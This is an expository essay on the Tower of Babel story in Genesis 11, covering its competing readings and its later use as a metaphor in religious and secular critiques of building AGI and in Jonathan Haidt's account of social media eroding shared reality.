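# The Tower of Babel in Arguments about AI and Shared Reality

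## The story in Genesis 11 and its main readings

The Tower of Babel is a story near the beginning of Genesis, the first book of the Hebrew Bible (Genesis 11:1–9). At the start of the story, all people speak one language. They settle on a plain and begin building a city with a very high tower. God then confuses their speech and scatters them, leaving the city unfinished. The story follows a long list of the descendants of Noah, who survived the flood, and precedes the family line that leads to Abraham.

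Most readers since antiquity have taken the Babel story to be about pride and its punishment. Jubilees, a Jewish retelling of Genesis from about 200 BCE, already presents it this way, and Milton, Bruegel and children's Bibles have kept that reading familiar. Others, including medieval rabbis and living scholars, have thought the builders committed a different fault or none at all. Anyone who compares something to Babel takes a side in this dispute, often without noticing, so the wording of Genesis 11 deserves a close reading.

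### The nine verses

At the start, the whole earth has one language and "the same words". People migrating from the east settle on a plain in Shinar, which is southern Mesopotamia. They fire bricks to use instead of stone, with bitumen for mortar. In verse 4 of the New Revised Standard Version, which Biblia's *Genesis 11:1–9* reproduces, they say they want a city, "a tower with its top in the heavens" and a name for themselves; "otherwise we shall be scattered abroad upon the face of the whole earth."

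God comes down to look. The only reason the narrator gives for what God does next is God's own statement that the builders are one people with one language, that this is only the beginning, and that "nothing that they propose to do will now be impossible for them" (11:6). So God decides to confuse their speech "so that they shall not understand one another's speech" (Jewish Publication Society translation, in Sefaria's *Story of Migdal Bavel*). He scatters them, and they stop building the city. The last verse explains the name Babel, Hebrew for Babylon, with a pun on *balal*, "to mix" or "to confuse".

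Nobody in these verses mentions pride, and the narrator never calls the builders wicked or says that the tower fell. Later writers added the fall. In Jubilees, part of which appears in SermonIndex's *The Tower of Babel*, God sends a wind that knocks the tower down. In Genesis Rabbah, a collection from about the fifth century that Sefaria's *Bereshit Rabbah* gives in Hebrew and English, the rabbis remark that Scripture spells out the sins of the flood generation but not those of the tower's builders. One rabbi thinks the builders finished the tower and abandoned only the city. Another reports that a third of the tower burned, a third sank into the ground and a third still stands. This kind of commentary is midrash, the ancient and medieval rabbinic interpretation that fills gaps in a biblical text, often with added stories.

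Four readings compete to supply what the narrator left out.

| Reading | Verse it rests on | What went wrong | The scattering | Its hardest verse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach | 11:4, the tower up to heaven and the wish for a name | Pride: the builders tried to pass the limits God had set for human beings | Punishment | 11:6, where God speaks of ability and not of arrogance |
| Power | 11:6, "nothing… will now be impossible" | The builders' united power was real, and dangerous | Protection | 11:5, where God must come down to see the tower |
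| Uniformity | 11:1, "the same words" | Forcing everyone into one language, one project and one centre | A correction that puts God's plan back on course | 11:3, where the builders urge one another on and nobody compels them |
| Origins | 11:9, the dispersal of peoples and languages | Nothing | Plan | 11:7, where God means people not to understand each other |

### Overreach

The fullest ancient version of the overreach reading comes from the Jewish historian Josephus, in *The Antiquities of the Jews*, written late in the first century. In his account, God orders Noah's descendants to send out colonies so that they will cultivate the earth and not quarrel. They refuse, crediting their prosperity to their own strength and suspecting that God wants to separate them to oppress them more easily. Nimrod, a hunter and king whom Genesis mentions in the previous chapter but not in the Babel story,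 uses this mood to establish a tyranny. He promises a tower too high for any new flood to reach, and revenge for the ancestors who drowned. The builders use bitumen to keep the water out. Because the flood had taught people nothing, God decides not to destroy the builders and gives them different languages instead.

Josephus added nearly everything that makes the builders guilty in his version. The tyrant, the revenge and the contempt for God have no basis in the nine verses of Genesis 11, though the command to spread out has some in Genesis 9:1, where God tells Noah's family to "fill the earth."

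Augustine adds less to the story in *City of God*, written in the early fifth century. He also makes Nimrod the founder, since Genesis 10 places the beginning of Nimrod's kingdom at Babylon, and he insists that the Greek text calls Nimrod a hunter "against the Lord", where other translators had put "before the Lord". But he sees that no tower, however high, could harm God, so he places the offence in the intention. He thinks the penalty fits because rulers dominate by giving spoken orders, and a man who would not understand God's commands is punished by having nobody understand his own.

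On this reading God was never in any danger, so it is very strange that in verse 6 he talks about what the builders will be able to do and not about their arrogance. Verse 4 is also weaker evidence than it looks. Rashbam, a twelfth-century French commentator whose remarks appear in Sefaria's *Parashat Noach ~ Towers, sins and destructions*, pointed to Deuteronomy 1:28, where Moses describes the Canaanite cities as having walls up to heaven. God did not destroy those walls for their height. He concluded that building a high tower cannot have been the sin, and that the builders went wrong by staying in one valley when God had told people to fill the earth.

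### Power

Readers who take verse 6 literally reach a less comfortable conclusion, the power reading. On this reading, the builders were right that together they could do whatever they planned, and God set a limit when they had only begun.

The nearest parallel is the expulsion from Eden. In Genesis 3:22 God observes that the man "has become like one of us", foresees that he may now also eat from the tree of life and live for ever, and drives him out of the garden. In both stories God notices a new human ability, considers what it could lead to, and removes people from the place before that can happen. He also speaks in the plural in both ("one of us", "let us go down"). Ron Hendel, a Hebrew Bible scholar at Berkeley interviewed in The Christian Century's *Is the Tower of Babel wobbling?*, notes that the same Hebrew word is translated "see" in God's remark about Adam and "look" in 11:6. Hendel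 thinks Babel is about hubris, among other things, so the parallel is not exclusive to the power reading. It shows that God, in these chapters, can restrict people because of what they have become able to do, even if they have also done wrong.

Readers disagree about whom God protects by dividing human language. The Jewish philosopher Philo of Alexandria, in a passage from Perseids' *De Confusione Linguarum*, reports the view that God did it as a remedy, to protect people from each other by preventing them from cooperating in wickedness. In a harsher reading, God is guarding his own position. The American rabbi Shai Held (2017), in *The Babel story is about the dangers of uniformity*, dismisses that reading as a primitive allegory about an insecure deity. The rabbis of Genesis Rabbah also disagree about whether unity was the problem. Rabbi Neḥemya takes God's remark that the builders are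 one people with one language as the explanation for their rebellion. Rabbi Yehuda takes the same remark in their favour, to mean that because they are one people, God will accept them if they repent.

Verse 5 is a problem for the power reading. God has to come down to see the tower, and OUPblog infers that its height can hardly have been what bothered him. A defender of the power reading can fairly reply that God himself calls the work a beginning, so the danger lay in later projects. But this reply puts the builders' great power entirely in the future, because so far they have only baked bricks and built part of a city.

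### Uniformity

Naftali Zvi Yehuda Berlin (1816–1893), usually known as the Netziv, headed a famous Talmudic academy at Volozhin. He noted that everyone in verse 1 uses "the same words", but the narrator never says what those words were. He explained that God was troubled because everyone's words were the same, whatever their content. Sefaria gives his explanation in Hebrew and English.

The Netziv explains the rest of the story on that basis. The builders dread scattering because their society depends on agreement, and people's opinions naturally differ, so anyone who moves away may start to think differently. They want every other city to be subject to theirs, since the whole world cannot fit into one. The tower is a watchtower, built high so that they can see anyone trying to leave. They burn dissenters, as they tried to burn Abraham in the legend. When God says in verse 6 that nothing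 will stop them, the Netziv takes him to mean that they will suppress every other opinion by force, and that this will end in murder.

The Hebrew gives some support to reading the tower as a watchtower. Walton (1995), in *The Mesopotamian Background of the Tower of Babel Account and Its Implications*, identifies the building as a ziggurat, a Mesopotamian temple tower, but concedes that the Hebrew word for the tower mainly refers to military towers and watchtowers.

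Held builds on the Netziv and adds evidence from the surrounding chapters. God's first blessing to human beings, which he repeats to Noah after the flood, is to increase and fill the earth, so scattering people can hardly be a plain punishment, since it returns them to the task they had refused. Held also notices that nobody in the story has a name, although the builders want to make a name for themselves. Genealogies come before and after the story, and the second opens with Noah's son Shem, whose name is the Hebrew word for "name".

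Held illustrates what anonymity does to people with a midrash from chapter 24 of *Pirkei de-Rabbi Eliezer*, a rabbinic work of the early Middle Ages. Rabbi Phineas explains that the plain had no stones, so the builders baked bricks and raised the tower seven *mils* (about six kilometres). Workers carried bricks up a ramp on the east side and came down another on the west. If a man fell and died, nobody paid attention. If a brick fell, they sat down and wept, and asked when another would come to replace it. The story is psychologically accurate, because replacing a brick on a tower that high takes a long climb, while there are plenty of men. But nothing in Genesis supports this story or the Netziv's claim that dissenters were burned. Both show what later readers feared in great collective projects.

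Jonathan Sacks, then Britain's Chief Rabbi, reaches a similar conclusion by another route in *The Dignity of Difference* (2002), a lecture that shares its title with his book. Speaking less than a year after the attacks of September 11, he argues against "Plato's ghost", his name for the belief that truth must be the same for everyone everywhere. He reasons that people who hold this belief must convert those who disagree, and if they fail, may have to conquer them and in the end perhaps kill them. Sacks finds the opposite movement in Genesis, where the first eleven chapters concern humanity as a whole, with a shared culture. After "the collapse of the global project" at Babel, God turns to one family and asks it to be different, which Sacks argues is meant to teach everyone that God can be found in people unlike themselves. This argument depends much more on where Babel stands in Genesis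 than on what happens there, so a reader who finds the Netziv's police state far-fetched could still accept it.

No one in the nine verses forces anyone. The builders "said to one another, 'Come, let us make bricks'", which sounds like enthusiasm. Held's best answer is that Genesis 10 has already described peoples with their own lands and languages, so the single language of chapter 11 must be an attempt to undo a diversity God had begun. Augustine had also noticed this mismatch between the chapters, but he explained it by saying that the narrator goes back to a time before the languages divided. His explanation fits the opening better, because the whole earth has one language there before anyone has built anything. The rabbis in Sefaria's text of Genesis Rabbah take the shared language in verse 1, where the Netziv found a reign of terror, as proof that the builders loved each other. They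 say this is why a remnant of the tower generation survived, while the flood generation robbed each other and left no survivors outside Noah's family.

### Origins

Theodore Hiebert, an Old Testament scholar at McCormick Theological Seminary, thinks the builders of Babel did nothing wrong. His article "The Tower of Babel and the Origin of the World's Cultures" appeared in the *Journal of Biblical Literature* in 2007, and *The Christian Century* reported its argument in some detail.

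Hiebert focuses on the city rather than the tower, because the city is what the builders stop building in verse 8. He reads the tower's "top in the heavens" as a Near Eastern idiom for great height that implies no attack on God, which is close to Rashbam's reading. The builders say they want to stay together, and Hiebert sees nothing arrogant in that. Hendel takes the word "look" in God's speech in verse 6 as an echo of Eden, but Hiebert takes it as an ordinary way to introduce a description, so God is stating the situation without alarm. Hiebert translates the verbs for God's actions as "mix", as in a recipe, and "disperse", which are milder than the usual translations. He also notes that the narrator plainly describes both wrongdoing and punishment in the earlier stories of Adam and Eve, Cain, and the flood, but describes neither at Babel. He therefore places Babel at the start of a new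 age after the flood, in which God fills the earth with different peoples, and concludes that the story presents cultural diversity as "God's design for the world".

Hiebert's thesis had a mixed reception. Kent Richards, then executive director of the Society of Biblical Literature, said it accurately presented current thinking, and the scholars Walter Brueggemann and Richard Elliott Friedman supported it. Two critics responded in the same journal, John Strong in *Shattering the image of God* (2008) and André LaCocque in "Whatever Happened in the Valley of Shinar?" LaCocque went on to write a book about Babel, according to Middleton (2012) in *The Deceptive Simplicity of Babel*.

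In The Christian Century's report, Hendel accepts that the story explains the origin of the world's cultures but objects that it does more than that. In the second half, God systematically reverses what the people did and hoped for in the first, and Hendel hears surprise, regret and punishment in God's speech. He also sees criticism of Babylon's greatness and a contrast between the builders and Abraham, who gets a great name in the next chapter without building anything.

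A midrash in chapter 38 of Sefaria's Genesis Rabbah shows that an ancient reader could hear "mix" as far from neutral. Rabbi Abba bar Kahana plays on the Hebrew for "let us confuse", *navla*, which resembles *nevela*, "carcass". One builder asks another for an axe, is handed a shovel, and splits the other man's skull with it. The pun is not evidence about grammar, and Hiebert may well be right about the verb. But the midrash follows the rest of verse 7 closely, because God mixes the languages there *so that* people will not understand each other. A story that only explained where languages came from would not need that purpose. Hiebert has good grounds for saying that the narrator never calls the scattering a punishment. It is much harder to believe that God has no objection to what the builders are doing, since he acts to stop them cooperating and brings about the one thing they said they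 feared.

### Pentecost

Christians have long found an answer to Babel in the second chapter of Acts, a New Testament book about the first followers of Jesus. At the feast of Pentecost, the Holy Spirit comes upon them in Jerusalem and they begin to speak in other languages. A crowd from many countries gathers, and each person hears the followers speaking in his own language.

Pentecost reverses only part of the Babel story. It reverses verse 7, since people who speak different languages understand the same message. It does not reverse verse 9, because they keep their own languages instead of recovering the original one. Universitat Pompeu Fabra's *From Babel to Pentecost* describes the restored unity as spiritual, not linguistic.

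That is hard to reconcile with the view that the languages themselves were the penalty for pride, because a full pardon should have removed them. It fits the uniformity and origins readings much better. Most of the crowd probably knew some Greek or Aramaic, so the speakers could have reached them in a common language without a miracle, but in Acts each listener hears his own. The miracle does not produce agreement either, since some of those present sneer that the speakers are drunk (Acts 2:13).

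## The charge that building AGI repeats the builders' overreach

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. Several companies are openly trying to build it, and some hope to go on to superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best human experts at nearly everything. Christian writers were comparing this effort to Babel before ChatGPT was released. Christianity Today's *How Artificial Super-Intelligence Is Today's Tower of Babel* (2020) appeared more than two years earlier, after Microsoft unveiled a supercomputer it had built with OpenAI.

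Written out, the comparison is a short argument:

1. The builders of Babel sought something that belongs to God.
2. Seeking it is wrong, or leads to ruin.
3. The people building AGI seek the same thing.
4. So building AGI is wrong, or will lead to ruin.

Anyone who holds the origins reading will reject premise 1, since on that reading the builders did nothing wrong. Those who accept the premise disagree about whether the "something" is a place in heaven, unlimited ability, or the power to create a being in one's own image. The argument works only if the "something" is the same in premises 1 and 3, and the builders in Genesis never try to create anyone.

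Critics disagree more than the "or" in premise 2 suggests. Some think AGI will fail, some think it is wrong even if it succeeds, and some think it is dangerous because it may succeed. The first and third views conflict, since a project that is certain to fail can hardly be dangerous because it may succeed.

### The project will fail

In January 2024, William Dembski, a prominent advocate of intelligent design, published *Artificial General Intelligence as an Idol for Destruction*, a long attack on AGI. He calls the tower "the closest thing to AGI in the Bible". He thinks the tower's builders should have seen that however high they went, there would always be higher to go, and he expects AGI "to run aground on the hubris of its builders".

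Dembski's main argument is that revering a machine as superior to people is idolatry. An idol puts something lesser in the place of something greater, and he considers people greater than technology because they make it. He grants that a machine can outperform its maker at a task. Blaise Pascal's seventeenth-century calculating machine may have done some arithmetic better than Pascal, but nobody would say that it exceeded him "in order of being". Dembski also holds that the human mind is not a mechanical device, and concludes that AGI will always remain science fiction.

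He made a more testable claim in a later instalment, which Mind Matters (2024) excerpted. He wrote that AI systems "can't output anything fundamentally new" and that they break down if they learn from their own output without fresh information from people.

The claim about novelty has become harder to defend. In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced that its AI system AlphaEvolve had found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices (square grids of numbers, here complex numbers) with 48 multiplications. For methods that can be reused on larger matrices, the record had been 49 since the mathematician Volker Strassen's work in 1969. Dembski could reply that people supplied the question and the mathematics the system learned from. But human mathematicians also get most of their questions and training from other people, so by that standard very few human discoveries would be new either.

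Dembski's larger prediction is still open, since a system that finds a new algorithm may fall well short of people at other things. But each such discovery makes his "never" depend more on his philosophical view of the mind.

Dembski considers what would follow if somebody achieved AGI. He compares this to a cult that worships superior aliens who then land. He sets the possibility aside for lack of evidence, and adds that the idol gets its power from people's faith that AGI is attainable, whether or not it is. His charge of idolatry therefore doesn't depend on whether AGI is ever built, but his prediction of failure, which is the part of his argument he took from Babel, still does.

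Genesis 11 supports that prediction poorly. If the tower could never have succeeded, God had no need to interrupt it, and in verse 6 he expects that nothing the builders propose will be impossible for them.

### The project is wrong even if it succeeds

Mark Sears has worked in AI for a decade and plans to build 15 AI start-ups in five years. In December 2024 he told The Gospel Coalition, an evangelical website, that the ambition to replicate humanity in artificial form "echoes the hubris of the Babel builders". He sees the pursuit of superintelligence as something worse, "an attempt to create our own God". Both charges would apply even if the technology worked.

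Sears is less worried about killer robots than about chatbots that pretend to love their users and slowly weaken those users' relationships with other people. He believes that God made human beings, and not machines, in his image, and concludes that AI should never pretend to feel emotion, that people should not give it a human name, and that robots should not look like us.

The novelist and essayist Paul Kingsnorth is much harsher. In a 2023 essay for The Free Press, he asks why developers keep building something that frightens them, and suspects a supernatural force is at work. He quotes the transhumanist Martine Rothblatt ("we are making God") and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who answers the question of whether God exists with "Not yet". Kingsnorth writes that such people are trying "to steal the gods themselves, or to build their own versions".

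He does not mention Babel there, and in a companion piece, *The Neon God*, he uses the images of Faust and the tree of knowledge. By 2025 he had adopted the comparison. The Worthy House's *Against the Machine* (2025), a combative review of his book of the same name, quotes him on "the new techno-Babel we are building".

Casey Shutt, a pastor in Oklahoma City, had by then explained the link between Kingsnorth's charge and Genesis 11 in *AI and the Forces of Darkness*, published in Mere Orthodoxy. The builders wanted protection and a name, both of which God promises Abraham as a gift in the next chapter. Shutt concludes that the builders' offence was trying to get them by their own effort, without God. This is probably the best version of premise 1, because people can seek security and glory through a tower or through a computer.

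One objection is that building a tool does not prove a motive like that of Babel's builders. Shutt cites the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who thinks that talk of "intelligence" has turned an ordinary tool into a mythical creature. Kingsnorth answers that "technology is not neutral", and that every device wants something from its user. He is partly right, because designers do build their own aims into products, but an app designed to hold people's attention is no evidence that its designers want to replace God. Shutt answers that a spiritual intelligence could be using the tool for its own ends. Nobody can check that, and Shutt himself doesn't expect an answer about demons before the end of the world.

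The argument also seems to apply to far too many things. A medieval cathedral is a very tall building that brought its city fame, and a vaccine overcomes a limit that people once thought God had set. Charles Haywood, who wrote the Worthy House review, complains that Kingsnorth's case implies "all tools are defective", and suspects that Kingsnorth doesn't see why Chartres Cathedral is better than a heap of oyster shells.

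The critics answer that the charge depends on motive. Dembski says an expected advance becomes an idol only when hope for it turns into zealotry "aimed at dethroning God". Kingsnorth wants people to ask what, or whom, each device ultimately serves, and he refuses to own a smartphone on that basis. Shutt allows that AI could develop in a way that serves God, though he sees little sign of it in the big technology companies. These are reasonable ways to exempt the cathedral from the charge, but they mean the critics need evidence about what AI developers want.

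That evidence is patchy. Dembski cites reports that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, led chants of "Feel the AGI!", and that its co-founder Sam Altman described AGI as a "magic intelligence in the sky". Both men were building AGI. Kingsnorth relies more on transhumanists, who want technology to carry people beyond human biology and who often have no part in building the leading models. He also quotes the journalist Ezra Klein, who found that many developers, though "not all", felt a responsibility to bring a new form of intelligence into the world, which is very different from wanting to make a god. And Sears, who builds AI companies, calls AI a "gift from God".

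A critic could fairly reply that a project, like the tower, has a goal regardless of what its workers think. But the usual stated goal of AGI is a machine that can do human work, and the two sides disagree about whether such a machine would usurp God's place. The moral charge is plausible against particular people with particular ambitions, but much weaker against AGI as such.

### The project is dangerous because it may succeed

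The power reading avoids most of these problems. AI and Faith's *The Man Who Invented AGI and the Tower We're Still Building* credits the physicist Mark Gubrud with coining the term "artificial general intelligence" in 1997 to warn about minds that people could not control. On this reading, unlimited ability belongs to God, and the charge doesn't depend on the builders being arrogant. A modest team with kind intentions could do just as much damage. The charge also no longer applies to cathedrals and vaccines, because neither lets its makers do whatever they propose.

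The comparison has other weaknesses. In Genesis the danger lies in what the builders will do next, and the tower itself does nothing, while Gubrud feared that what people build might act against them. Babel's builders were also a single people working together, whereas AI companies compete, which is one reason they hurry. So Babel is a better match for the fear that AI will give a few people too much power than for the fear that it will escape everyone's control.

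Secular critics of AGI tend to prefer a different story from Babel. In his lecture *Frankenstein in Fact and Fiction*, the economic historian Robert Skidelsky (2024) calls the pursuit of superintelligence "the God Project" and traces it from Mary Shelley's novel through the mathematician John von Neumann to today's technology billionaires. Unlike the tower, Frankenstein's creature turns on its maker. Skidelsky replaces God with "ordinary humanity" and "the common decencies of life", and accuses the project's philosophers of overriding them for the sake of an abstract future good. *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, by the humanist chaplain Greg Epstein, describes a faith with its own digital deities and threats of damnation.

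Secular humanists seem rarely to bring up Babel themselves. Erik Larson, who writes about AI, does so without appealing to God in Mind Matters' *The New Tower of Babel* (2024), but he uses the story to say that public debate has lost its common language, and he doesn't object to overreach. He would be grateful to discover the formula for AGI, and he compares warring against AI to warring against cars or X-ray machines. He is also a fellow of the Discovery Institute, the main home of the intelligent design movement, so he is a doubtful example of a secular humanist.

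Inframethodology's *An Infamous Device*, a post on a Copenhagen Business School blog, is a closer match. It asks whether AI is our version of Nimrod's "vile plan", a phrase from Dante. In Dante's account, each trade on the building site ended up with its own language, and the more skilled the work, the more barbaric the language. The post asks whether our descendants will look back on AI with Dante's contempt, which would make them the judge instead of God, though they might be grateful for it.

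A critic who leaves God out of the argument has to restate premise 1 as a claim that there is something nobody should have, and then explain why nobody should have it. Skidelsky's appeal to common decency is one such explanation, and it works equally well without the tower story.

### *Magnifica Humanitas*

Pope Leo XIV made the comparison most prominently in May 2026, in *Magnifica Humanitas*, his first encyclical (a formal letter of papal teaching). The Vatican had already warned in a January 2025 note against "the presumption of substituting God for an artifact" (quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, 2025). Leo turns that general warning into a choice between two building projects.

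In sections 7 to 10 and 16, Leo sets out the choice between Babel and the rebuilding of Jerusalem's walls under Nehemiah, a Jewish official of the Persian empire whose story has its own book in the Hebrew Bible. As Leo tells it, Nehemiah "did not impose solutions from above" but gave each family a section of the wall to rebuild, listened to their concerns and coordinated their work.

Leo insists that the choice is not between yes and no to technology, since Babel and Jerusalem were both construction sites. Judging a project by who takes part in it and who controls it answers the problem of cathedrals and vaccines better than appealing to the makers' private motives, because outsiders can see participation and control.

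Leo calls the danger the "Babel syndrome" and combines two readings of Genesis 11 to explain it. He draws on the overreach reading when he says that people have forgotten where their power comes from, and on the uniformity reading when he warns against "the pretense that a single language" could turn everything into data, even what is mysterious about a human being. Defenders of large language models, AI systems trained on very large amounts of text to produce and interpret language, reply that these systems can protect linguistic diversity. That answers only part of Leo's worry, because he is also concerned about what happens to a person whom others know only as data.

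Pride and uniformity need not go together. A company might want only to sell a useful assistant and end up with most of the world relying on it, which would be uniformity without much pride. A lone zealot trying to create a god would be proud but would not impose any uniformity. Leo's example of Nehemiah helps more with the company, because Leo praises him for sharing out the work. Even there, Leo leaves a lot open. The economist Benito Arruñada complained within days that the encyclical contained "much warning against Babel, little plan for Jerusalem".

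### Two responses to the encyclical

In the Jesuit magazine America in June 2026, Cathleen Chopra-McGowan, who teaches Hebrew Bible at Santa Clara University, objected to both halves of Leo's contrast. Leo treats the builders as people who forgot the true source of their power. She thinks the danger in the text is that they really are powerful, citing verse 6 and the parallel with Eden, where God keeps immortality for the divine realm. A world with one language is "governable", she writes, and people become easier to monitor, predict and control when all information flows through the same systems. Her reading combines the power and uniformity readings and does not depend on the builders being proud.

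Her objection to Nehemiah is more damaging. In the last chapter of his book, he boasts about punishing Judeans who had married outsiders, saying "I beat some of them and pulled out their hair." She describes him as an administrator who managed imperial resources, enforced compliance and decided who belonged in the city. She does not think this rules out Leo's use of him, and Leo could point out that the families rebuild their sections in chapter 3, long before the beatings in chapter 13. But in chapter 13 Nehemiah also has the city gates shut to keep traders out on the Sabbath, so he uses the wall that the families built together to enforce his rules. An AI company can likewise share the work and keep control, by letting millions of people build on its model while setting the terms for all of them.

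In *The Pope Found Babel in AI. Here's What Rabbis Saw* (2026), Jules Polonetsky and Omer Tene, two specialists in privacy law and policy, turn instead to Jewish commentary and draw three lessons from it. The first comes from the midrash in which the builders weep for a fallen brick and ignore a fallen man, which they apply to firms that treat displaced workers as "line items" and to weapons that select their own targets. These complaints are serious, but they concern how people use AI and would stand even if nobody were trying to build AGI.

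The next lesson is about concentrated power. By their count, two governments, about six companies and a handful of individuals hold most of the computing power, money and talent behind advanced AI. They cite a rule of the Sanhedrin, ancient Israel's high court, that acquitted a defendant in a capital case if every judge voted guilty, because judges who all agreed had presumably stopped thinking. They likewise distrust a single global framework for AI, and think differences between countries' rules may be "our last safeguard" against any one company or country defining the human future.

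This advice is good if the danger is uniformity, but it could be terrible if the danger is AGI itself, because one permissive country would be enough for someone to build it. Readers who fear the builders' power will want a limit that applies everywhere, as God's did in the story, though those who fear uniformity will see a worldwide limit as another Tower of Babel.

Their last lesson concerns systems that people can no longer understand. They recall the midrash in which a builder asks for an axe and gets a shovel, and they imagine AI-designed markets and institutions that work efficiently but make no sense to anyone living under them. "You cannot explain the bond market to an ant," they write, and we could become the ants. Human ambition would then cause the confusion of tongues as a side effect, without God having to impose it.

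In Genesis the builders stop understanding each other, not the tower, so the comparison is loose. People already live with a great deal they cannot follow, though usually some human expert can. Mathematics has a partial solution, because some AI systems write their proofs in a formal language that a computer can check. People can then trust the result before anyone has followed every step. Nobody has a similar check for whether a market or a legal system is fair, partly because people would first have to agree on what fairness means.

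## Jonathan Haidt's use of Babel for the loss of shared reality

Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University, thinks Americans are losing the ability to agree on questions of that kind, or even on basic facts. Unlike the critics of AGI, he compares people today to the builders of Babel after their work had stopped, when they could no longer understand each other. In his April 2022 Atlantic essay *Why the Past 10 Years of American Life Have Been Uniquely Stupid*, he called Babel the best metaphor he had found for what happened to America in the 2010s. He describes a loss of shared reality, meaning the facts, stories and trusted institutions that members of a society accept in common.

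### How the tower fell

Haidt names three forces that hold a large secular democracy together when its citizens have no common ancestry or religion: social capital (wide networks of people who trust each other), strong institutions and shared stories. He argues that social media weakened all three, and he blames changes to the platforms after 2009 more than people going online.

Haidt considers the early Facebook relatively harmless, because users posted photos and family news and their friends saw everything in the order it was posted. In 2009 Facebook added the "like" button and Twitter added "retweet". Facebook copied retweeting with its "share" button, which reached smartphones in 2012. Facebook used data from likes to build algorithms that showed each user more of what held their attention. Posts that stirred up emotion, especially anger at other groups, spread best. Rewarded with likes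 and shares, users learned to perform for strangers and join in attacks. An engineer who had worked on the retweet button later compared it to giving a four-year-old a loaded weapon. Haidt prefers to compare it to a dart gun, because a cruel tweet hurts but doesn't kill, and he estimates that Facebook and Twitter handed out about a billion of them.

Haidt argues that a few people make most of the attacks on social media. He cites the political scientists Alexander Bor and Michael Bang Petersen, who found in eight studies that going online lets a small number of aggressive people reach many more victims, but does not make most people more hostile. He also cites a survey of 8,000 Americans by the group More in Common, in which the groups furthest to the right (6 percent of the population) and furthest to the left (8 percent) shared political content more than anyone else.

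Most of Haidt's argument depends on the next step, the loss of disagreement within institutions. People are bad at noticing their own mistakes and need others to disagree with them, and universities, courts and newspapers had made disagreement routine. Once a single remark could provoke a mob, Haidt writes, professors and editors began keeping their doubts to themselves. His example is David Shor, a progressive analyst who in 2020 tweeted a link to a study showing that violent protests in the 1960s had cost Democrats votes. Critics accused him of "anti-Blackness", and his employer soon dismissed him, though it denies that the tweet was the reason. Haidt calls the result "structural stupidity", meaning that institutions now punish the people who would have caught their errors, not that anyone has become less intelligent. The public then trusts those institutions less and stops believing the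 stories they tell.

Haidt dates the fall of the tower to between 2011 and 2015. In 2011, protest movements organised online and demanded the end of institutions they had no plan to replace. In 2015, Donald Trump rose on the right and a new activism rose on the left. Haidt grants that Democrats and Republicans had been drifting apart since the 1970s, and that Fox News and the Republican leader Newt Gingrich made the division worse in the 1990s. So he claims that social media greatly deepened an old split and opened many new ones.

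Haidt says Babel is about "the fragmentation of everything" and not about tribalism, because he sees people losing a common language within the left and within the right, and inside companies, universities and families. Two hostile tribes would each still have a common language. He borrows an image from Martin Gurri, a former CIA analyst, who said the mass audience of the television age had looked into one huge mirror and the public now lives among the broken pieces. Haidt described the curse of Babel more simply in a webinar that The Jerusalem Post reported on, saying "you can't even talk to the people next to you."

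### Taking the ruins without the verdict

Haidt admits that the ruined tower is not in Genesis. He takes the image from popular retellings because he wants readers to picture people wandering in the wreckage. The change matters more than he suggests, because people mourn ruins more readily than an unfinished city.

Russell Moore (2022) made this objection within two weeks, in *Fragmentation Is Not What's Killing Us*. Moore, an evangelical theologian, accepts most of Haidt's account of American life, but not his use of the story. "The problem wasn't the fragmentation," he writes. "The problem was the unity." In his reading, God broke up the builders' unity because it would have led them to death, and began a better kind with Abraham. Moore also doesn't think real unity is peaceful. When the apostle Peter stopped eating with Gentile Christians, probably to avoid trouble, Paul confronted him,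 and Moore thinks the quarrel served the church better than silence would have.

*Put Not Thy Trust in Technology*, a harsher reply published in Law & Liberty in May 2022, accuses Haidt of reversing the story's meaning, since for him "there was nothing wrong with the project. Its only problem was its failure." It argues that people who all speak and think alike stop examining themselves, and that a calmer public might be too willing to accept whatever experts and leaders say is true. This is close to the uniformity reading. On this view, anger and conflict come with freedom, and anyone who hopes to remove them with better technology is repeating the builders' mistake.

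Haidt quotes God's speech from Genesis 11:6 and tells readers that human hubris had offended God, but he never explains who in America was guilty of hubris before the fall, or what that hubris was. He could answer that a metaphor doesn't have to match in every detail, but he chose to include this one.

Part of the trouble is that Haidt uses the tower to stand for two things. When he describes the optimism of 2011, it is a connected world that technology companies had helped to build. When he describes the collapse, it is American democracy, and the same companies dissolve the mortar that held it together. If the tower is the connected world, his critics are right, and it makes little sense to mourn it. If it is democracy, then social media brought it down, and the guilt of the builders in Genesis doesn't affect how bad the damage is. Haidt's argument needs only the second meaning, so he should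 have dropped the first, along with the line about hubris. He can still use the story's aftermath without its judgment of the builders.

Haidt is also less attached to unity than his critics suppose. He quotes John Stuart Mill on the need to hear opposing views from people who believe them, and he says America can never go back to how things were before the internet. Most of his reforms would slow people down or weaken the extremes, and none would give Americans a single language. He wants open primaries with ranked-choice voting, proof that each widely promoted account belongs to a real person, and more unsupervised play for children. He also likes a proposal by Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, that once people have shared a post twice, the next person should have to copy and paste it to share it further.

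Moore's observation that the exhausted majority keeps the peace by staying quiet is a bigger problem for Haidt. In Haidt's own account, institutions failed because their members stopped disagreeing aloud, and the two extreme groups in the More in Common survey were the most uniform in their opinions. That sounds much more like the Netziv's Babel, where everyone has to use the same words, than like a scattered people. Haidt describes conformity within groups and incomprehension between them. In Genesis, the conformity comes before God's intervention and the incomprehension after it, so the story can't easily represent a society that has both.

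### Did social media do it?

When Haidt launched his After Babel newsletter in 2023, he wrote that he believed the change in the platforms after 2009 was the largest single cause of the chaos that followed. His main evidence in the essay was a working paper that Philipp Lorenz-Spreen, Lisa Oswald and colleagues later published as *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media and democracy* (2023). In the 496 articles they collected, greater use of digital media tended to go with lower political trust and more populism and polarization, especially in established democracies. In autocracies and young democracies, researchers more often found benefits, such as greater political participation. Haidt reported both sets of findings fairly. But most of the studies measured correlations, and people who are already angry about politics may spend more time online.

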